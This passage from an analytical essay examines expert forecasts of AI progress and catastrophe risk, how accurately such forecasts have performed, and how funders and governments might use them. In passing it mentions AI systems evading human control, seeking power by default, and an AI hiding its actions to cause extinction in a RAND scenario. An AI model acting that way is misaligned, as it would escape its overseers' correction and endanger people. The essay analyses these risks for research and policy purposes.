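In LEAP's second wave (August 18 to September 15, 2025), respondents gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports wide disagreement among the experts.

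| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Highest tenth gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 44.5% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 65.4% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 95% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. OpenAI solved Navier-Stokes about a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. On the 2027 question, the median expert's Brier penalty would be 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The forecasts for 2030 and 2040 don't count as further misses, because the same event settles all three.

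The superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. This was a similar mistake, and harder to excuse because they had already seen one solved. Other forecasters were no better prepared. Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, includes a Metaculus chart in which the expected date of a proof was still in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still far from 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

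Some of LEAP's low forecasts reflected the prize's rules more than expectations about AI. Several panelists gave AI almost no chance of meeting the 2027 or 2030 deadline because at least two years must pass between publication and an award. They were right that recognition would be slow. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the Clay Institute will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. But two panelists who both expected an early solution and a late award could have given very different forecasts. One could have answered 2% by counting only an award, and the other 60% by taking "solve" literally, so it would be a mistake to score them as if they disagreed about AI.

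Other versions of the question can still resolve differently. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that an AI system solve the problem independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. The median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Because Alpöge guided Claude's search, the Riemann proof might not qualify even after publication.

One more LEAP forecast can already be checked in part. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring each task by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview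 of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours. The public's median was too low within weeks, and the experts' median will also be too low if the record rises another 10% by the end of the year.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long horizons comes from politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants estimated how likely each listed country was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the declaration with a test explosion. In 1997 they also forecast whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

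The researchers counted people as experts if the topic was central to their professional work, and compared everyone's forecasts with a base-rate rule. The rule assigned every country a probability of change equal to the frequency later observed, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier penalties, so lower is better.

| Horizon | Nuclear: base-rate rule | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base-rate rule | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
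|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation did well even when forecasting 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders had no advantage over other participants at any horizon.

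Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, but some of that growth came from harder questions rather than fading skill. A border is more likely to change over 25 years than over five, which makes the outcome harder for any rule to predict. Comparing forecasters with the base-rate rule allows for this. At ten years, the nuclear experts' penalty was a third of the rule's, and at 25 years it was half. For borders, participants' penalty rose from about two-thirds of the rule's to nearly nine-tenths, so most of their advantage had disappeared.

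Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they study. The proliferation experts did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, by an average of 4 percentage points, but non-experts overestimated it by 6. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. People who study a threat therefore don't always exaggerate it more than others do, though this doesn't show that AI safety researchers resemble nuclear specialists.

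The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Participants gave probabilities in steps of ten points and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The nuclear results depend on just three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, unlike AI, to give forecasters a fair chance.

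The study also found that people didn't raise their forecasts enough as the period grew longer. A constant 10% risk every five years adds up to 41% over 25, but most people who started at 10% or higher gave less than a constant risk would imply. They might have expected the danger to fade. If people do the same with AI, though, their figures for 2100 may be too low compared with their figures for 2030.

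The closest parallel to AI catastrophe was a question about the use of nuclear weapons in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack occurred by 2022, so the experts got better scores. But that outcome is weak evidence about the true risk. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without an attack was 28%, so that outcome was only 3.6 times as likely if the risk was negligible. Had war broken out in the first decade, the experts would have scored worse than everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues write that one ill-timed nuclear war could cost top forecasters their standing.

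Nor does the experts' better record help anyone choose a figure for the next century, because both groups gave nearly the same one.

### Conjectures that were settled

Forecasts of wars and benchmarks don't test anyone's judgment about a conceptual claim such as the running example. Mathematics comes closer, because researchers often hold firm beliefs about a general statement for decades before someone proves or refutes it. The Riemann hypothesis can't yet be used to check their judgment, because most mathematicians believe it but nobody has proved or refuted it. Once such a statement is settled, beliefs about whether it was true should be scored separately from predictions of when it would be settled, since these may be different skills.

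Two well-known assumptions in computer science fared worse. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Standard methods take about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both with a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

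For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead. Someone who believed that 3SUM couldn't be solved much faster in practice has little reason to change her mind, even though the exact hypothesis was false. "Power-seeking" is also ambiguous between a precise claim and the looser one that people care about, but nobody has agreed on the precise version.

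People trust such assumptions in large part because many able people have tried and failed to find a faster method. That evidence became less reassuring once AI systems could search for methods that people had missed. The argument that AI is safe because no system has yet seized power has a similar weakness, since its evidence comes from systems less capable than the ones in dispute.

General agreement that a claim is true isn't enough to measure calibration. A researcher who was 75% sure of the 3SUM hypothesis gets a Brier penalty of 0.56, and one who was 99% sure gets 0.98. To score a whole field, someone would need credences from named people, recorded before the answers were known, for conjectures that held up as well as those that were refuted. The two hypotheses should also count as less than two independent failures, since one paper refuted both.

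There is still time to build such a record for other problems. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the probability on prediction markets that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. He considers this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low. P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Traders are forecasting when someone will settle it, but organizers could separately ask researchers which answer they expect and how sure they are.

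Even an excellent record on mathematical conjectures would show only how well a forecaster might do on conceptual claims at best. Mathematicians agree on exactly what their conjectures mean, and a computer can check a proof. Someone who is well calibrated under those conditions may do much worse on a claim that includes a vague phrase such as "by default".

### Misjudging progress and misjudging danger

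It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters must have underestimated the danger of AI because they underestimated its progress. For forecasts about 2100, that doesn't follow. Ignoring disasters caused by weaker systems, the risk is

P(highly capable AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | highly capable AI by 2100).

The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain that it would arrive by then and changed nothing else, their median risk would rise from 0.12% to only 0.13%. Their estimate is low because they think such AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and mathematics results don't test that belief.

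Faster progress should matter more to people who think speed itself is dangerous. Suppose someone considers only LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios and accepts the experts' median risk estimates of 2% and 10%. Raising her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise her overall risk estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%. The calculation depends on the two conditional risk estimates, neither of which has a track record.

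The errors might also reflect a general habit of expecting too little change. If that habit explains the superforecasters' low forecasts for both AI benchmarks and extinction, the benchmark results are some evidence that the extinction forecasts are too low. But the same habit made them more accurate than experts on climate technology, and the near-zero correlation in the XPT is no evidence that it distorted their extinction forecasts.

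The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that their 3% probability of extinction is right. The four AI results from the XPT measured only what the systems could do, and a person can foresee a powerful technology but misjudge how well society will handle it. Forecasts of how often AI systems evade human control, how much damage they do and how quickly governments respond would test that disputed judgment more directly.

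## Using the numbers to set priorities in alignment research

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two lines of research that cost the same. Line A would remove 2% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, which has probability p. Line B would remove 10% of the risk of an equally bad catastrophe that has a probability of 1%, so it would lower the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Line A would lower it by 0.02p, which is a larger reduction only if p is above 5%.

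The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration finished with medians of 20% and 0.12%. A does four times as much good as B at 20%, but B does about 42 times as much good as A at 0.12%. If the funder can't tell which side is right, she should choose A if she gives the concerned side more than about a quarter of the weight, because the weighted mean is then above 5%.

Other decisions don't depend on who is right. If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.1%, both medians are high enough to justify it. The skeptics' median is only just above 0.1%, though, and some of them gave far lower figures.

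It therefore helps to work out the break-even point before asking anyone for a probability. If every answer the funder would take seriously falls on the same side of that point, a better estimate won't change what she does. She would learn something from a proxy question that moved her from 20% to 30%, but it wouldn't help her choose between A and B.

We can treat credences in a conceptual claim the same way. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if advanced AI systems seek power by default and 0.5% if they don't. One project studies how to train systems out of power-seeking, and would remove 10% of the risk if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Another project improves monitoring and would remove 4% of the risk either way. At credence q in the claim, the training project lowers the risk by 0.5q percentage points and the monitoring project by 0.2q + 0.02(1 − q). Training is the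 better choice if q is above 6.25%, so people with credences of 30% and 90% should fund the same project. The break-even point is low because the risk is much smaller if the claim is false, which leaves little for monitoring to remove. If the risk were 5% in both cases, the break-even point would be 40% and they would disagree.

### How much the work would help

The share of the threat that line A would remove, 2% in the example, matters as much as p. If A removed 10% of the threat, it would beat B at any p above 1%. If A removed 0.2%, p would have to be above 50%. Someone who puts p at 0.12% should prefer A only if it would remove at least 83% of the threat.

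A person who thinks the risk is higher can have less reason to fund research to reduce it. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 60% because she thinks alignment is nearly impossible, and expects line A to remove 0.3% of that risk. Her colleague puts the risk at 20% and expects line A to remove 2% of it. Line A then lowers the risk by 0.18 percentage points by her estimates and by 0.4 points by his.

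*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) works through the same trade-off for a whole economy. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction about ten years away. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations.

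Jones also derives a rough condition for spending anything at all:

ξ × T × W > 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. A risk ten times lower gives 0.3 and the same advice. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", but that depends on ξ, which he assumed. About a third of his 10 million simulations, which varied the inputs at random, came out at zero.

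*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even at a 1% risk, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. The calculation assumes the payment removes the danger completely, so it gives the most the planner would pay for complete safety. That is a poor guide to a research budget if nobody knows how to achieve complete safety.

Surveys rarely ask how much a piece of work would help. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk was. Their experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe by the most percentage points for some of the largest risks. They warn that those risks may be easier to reduce, or that the reductions could be larger only because the starting probabilities were higher. Different experts may also have imagined different measures, since the survey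 described them in one sentence.

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 replied. Respondents said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area.

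Tractability affected the results, because eight areas, including securing access to models and eliciting what a model knows but doesn't say, scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. The ranking is fragile. The top area, how abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability, and it would have dropped to third if one person had rated its importance 4 instead of 5. The organizers mainly invited people who had published in these areas, so many were probably rating their own field. A score of 20 doesn't mean twice as much risk removed as a score of 10, because the ratings measure agreement with a statement rather than an amount of risk.

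Policy measures raise the same difficulty. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts about 11 kinds of measures over three rounds. The experts rated voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks as the two most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards as among the least. But they were judging both feasibility and desirability, so a measure that would remove most of the risk could rate badly because they didn't expect Congress to pass it. A funder deciding whether to campaign for that measure needs the two judgments separately.

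Asking directly for the effect of a grant probably won't work, because few people can tell a 20% risk from a 19.6% one. An organizer could instead ask for the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that developers adopt the result, and the share of the threat it would remove if they did. Answers of 20%, 50% and 20% multiply to the 2% assumed for line A. This method has all the problems of multiplying steps, but it lets the funder see which step she doubts.

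She also needs the right p, which is the risk if nobody does the extra work. Most surveys ask for the overall risk, and respondents who expect a strong safety effort will have lowered their answers. A reader commenting on an essay about these forecasts compares this to an asteroid that everyone expects engineers to deflect. The chance of an impact is then close to zero, but that would be an absurd reason to cancel the mission.

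*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) deals with this mismatch openly. It examines when two countries would keep an agreement on AI, which depends on the risk of catastrophe without one. It takes 10% from surveys about overall risk, on the grounds that the risk without coordination should be higher. If winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating, the agreement holds as long as a country that breaks it has less than a 74% chance of winning. Halving the risk to 5% lowers that threshold only to 70%. Keeping the risk at 10% but raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 lowers the threshold to 56%, so the estimate of risk matters less here than the value placed on winning.

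### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to any use of the probabilities by governments. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would include most funders of alignment research. But a government, they argue, must justify its decisions to the people those decisions burden. A skeptical citizen does not have to accept "some forecasters said 10%" as a reason for restricting the open release of AI models.

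Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. The choice of which drivers count as similar may change the insurer's answer by only 20% or so. For AI extinction, the suggested comparisons include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them provides any evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system.

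A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which people might trust if she has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could reveal whether she exaggerates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and by a tiny amount, so telling them apart would take around a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score and around a trillion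 with a Brier score.

The result of the thought experiment depends on the mix of questions. If every question concerned a one-in-a-million event, a few hundred would be enough to tell the two apart. So with enough independent rare events to ask about, researchers could find out who generally overestimates the probability of such events. They still couldn't show that someone who judges the risk of floods and plane crashes well is any good at judging the risk of human extinction from AI, so this part of the objection still holds.

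Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high, partly because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for reporting zero if the event then happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. They acknowledge in a note that her best report is strictly the average of her range, but this can still be far above the median. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the average is 3.4% and the median is 0.1%. A cost-benefit calculation needs the average, as it does with a group's answers.

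### Replies to the critique

One reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose the US government turns down a $10 billion program that would remove 2% of the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so rejecting the program makes sense on cost grounds only if the risk of extinction is below about 0.015%. Officials may have other reasons, such as doubting that the program would work that well or thinking they have no right to spend the money on something so contested. But if they say the risk is too small, they have made an estimate that deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

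Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would be worthwhile "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high. A better forecast wouldn't settle whether they are right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, because that depends on what governments owe their citizens.

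Stating a number also exposes disagreements that a word like "negligible" hides. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret numbers just as differently, since Lina Khan could call herself an optimist at 15%. Her remark shows that people feel differently about the same figure, but because she gave one, others could see that her idea of optimism was unusual.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should fall as the possible damage rises. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. His main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. Managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Price suggests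 that, with eight billion lives at stake, the risk from AI should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million.

Nearly everyone who has given a number puts the risk above that threshold. The skeptics' 0.12% is 12,000 times higher, and even Thorstad's 0.00002%, the lowest figure among Carlsmith's reviewers, is twice as high. Price's argument therefore needs only some confidence that the risk isn't absurdly small, not an accurate estimate. He adds that we can't avoid relying on imprecise and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is also one of the options.

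A bar that low doesn't help with priorities, because many other risks clear it as well. Anyone can also demand attention by describing a large enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but this won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider those figures worthless. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the harm, and a search for rival risks whose probability times harm is at least as high. Restrictions on AI would have to pass the same test, since they might also cause disasters.

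Price's argument supports paying for some research on AI risk, but not choosing line A over line B, which requires knowing whether p is above 5%. Elicited figures are still useful for finding out that two colleagues disagree and at which step, and for making decisions when all the serious estimates fall on the same side of a break-even point. A private funder can also act on her own credence without persuading the public. But the figures are much too weak to rank two risks whose estimates differ by a factor of two, or to be the main justification for a costly law.

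### Reporting a range

Someone who can't choose between 0.12% and 20% might give the whole range as her credence, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. This is more candid than a made-up 5%, but she still has to choose a line of research, and different rules for deciding with a range lead to different choices.

| Rule | Line A | Line B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only what is worse at every p in the range | Better at 20% | Better at 0.12% | Either |
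| Maximize the guaranteed reduction in risk | 0.002 points | 0.1 points | B |
| Minimize the two threats' combined risk in the worst case | 20.6% | 20.9% | A |
| Minimize the largest possible regret | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | A |

Regret here means how much more risk the other line would have removed. If half the money does half the good, the funder can lower her maximum regret by splitting the money between the two lines. Giving about three-quarters to A and a quarter to B limits her regret to 0.07 points, whichever end of the range is right.

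The rules in the middle two rows are both cautious, but they give different results because one is based on what the grant achieves and the other on how much danger remains. Both depend entirely on the ends of the range, so a single respondent who says 90% could change the decision. A funder who uses such a rule has to defend the endpoints as carefully as she would defend a single probability.

The permissive rule in the first row has a different drawback. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that it lets people turn down free money. Suppose someone's credence in a claim runs from 10% to 80%. She may refuse a bet that pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false, because she would expect to lose at 10%. She may also refuse a bet that pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, because she would expect to lose at 80%. Together the two bets would have earned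 her $5 whether or not the claim is true. She can avoid this by considering both bets at once, and a funder can likewise judge a whole portfolio instead of one grant at a time.

Caution about a range can also disadvantage other people. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how long AI development is delayed. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety knowledge each unit of research produces. To guarantee both, the regulator has to plan for the lowest productivity that can't be ruled out. Customers then wait longer for new AI systems than they would if the regulator knew the true productivity, and better evidence about productivity shortens the extra wait.

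Putting a probability distribution over the range avoids these rules, but the result is easy to misread. Jones drew the risk uniformly from 0% to 2% and reports that the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. This is the average of the levels that would be best if the government knew the true inputs in each simulation. A government that doesn't know them must pick a single level, which could be quite different. With inputs close to the middle of each range, the best level was 15.8%.

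### How figures mislead once published

News coverage of a probability can leave out part of what it measures. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by reporting a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". The experts in the Delphi study rated a level of harm that also included $100 billion in losses with no deaths. Axios gives the full definition further down, but a reader who stops at the first sentence will remember the figure as a chance of mass deaths.

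Specialists also lose details when they cite these estimates. Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the median for AI experts, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The popular shorthand "P(doom)" makes such details easier to lose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization.

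Deference causes a less visible error. Suppose one researcher has studied the question for years and says 20%. Three others would independently say 1%, but they respect her judgment and move halfway toward her estimate, to 10.5%. A survey of all four reports a median of 10.5%, although the median of their independent estimates is 1%. Deference also raises the mean from 5.75% to 12.9% and gives her estimate 62.5% of the weight. With a break-even point of 5%, the survey's median favors line A, but the median of the independent estimates favors line B.

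The three may have been right to defer, but it is a mistake to treat the results as four separate opinions. The mistake grows if the survey is published and others defer to it in turn. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen with the XPT, whose medians now give future forecasters an obvious starting point. Organizers can ask each person for two answers, one based only on her own assessment of the arguments and one that takes other people's views into account. They should pool the first answers, though each person should act on her second.

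People can also use a probability to show which group they belong to. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. They offer no data, and a very low figure could also show loyalty among people who dislike that community. Anonymous answers would reduce the temptation to choose a number for this reason, and comparing them with what the same people say in public would show how strong the temptation is.

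### Who has used the numbers, and who has refused

The US Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The research organization RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and covered AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes (RAND, 2024).

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer writes that he and his colleagues on a separate RAND team doubted that extinction probabilities were useful for policy. Instead of forecasting, they asked how an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. They concluded that nuclear weapons probably could not do it, but that engineered pathogens or a few hundred million tons of powerful greenhouse gases might. The system would also need to adopt extinction as an aim, control the necessary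 equipment, get human help to hide its actions, and keep running without people.

This approach identifies defenses, such as watching for new pathogens and restricting those gases, without a figure for p. Vermeer also supports AI safety research on the grounds that it reduces smaller and more certain harms. But he rejects shutting down AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Weighing those benefits against the catastrophe requires some idea of how likely it is, which the scenarios don't provide.

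Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI, according to the government-backed report described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report can't give officials a consensus number, but it shows them that any single figure they hear is contested.

The clearest example of a funder using these forecasts involves AI progress rather than extinction. The XPT's organizers say it helped prompt Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. Participants had expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that expected progress did little to explain their disagreement about AI's danger. Open Philanthropy could act on this without deciding whether the risk of extinction was 0.38% or 3%.

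*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project that would give elicited numbers much more power. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk that each leading company creates, which would be capped at, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed at the cap all year would create a risk of about 11%. More importantly, nobody could check the assessors' estimates against outcomes, and two competent assessors might differ by a factor of a hundred, so whoever appointed them would in effect decide whether the company could continue.

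### What a published figure should state

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an extinction probability is informative only if its time horizon, its assumptions about how people deploy AI, its evidence and its definition of the outcome are clear. The result from the adversarial collaboration could be reported like this:

*Eleven people recruited for their concern about AI gave a median probability of 20%, with answers from 2.4% to 55%, that AI will cause human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years by 2100. They answered in 2023, after eight weeks of paid discussion with eleven skeptics, whose median was 0.12%.*

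This takes two sentences and prevents most of the misreadings above. A longer version should also include how much safety work the respondents expected, because a funder needs to know whether the estimates already include the benefit of her grant. It should also cover whether respondents gave their own impressions or adjusted them toward other people's, and what would have changed their minds.

Saeri and colleagues explain in a note that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". This caveat is a useful model, but it would do more good beside the headline figure. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence as well, and praise the XPT for doing so. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and publish the totals.

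Organizers should also release the individual answers, with names removed. A funder whose break-even point is 5% can then count how many people gave a higher probability and read their reasons, which she can't do with only a median.
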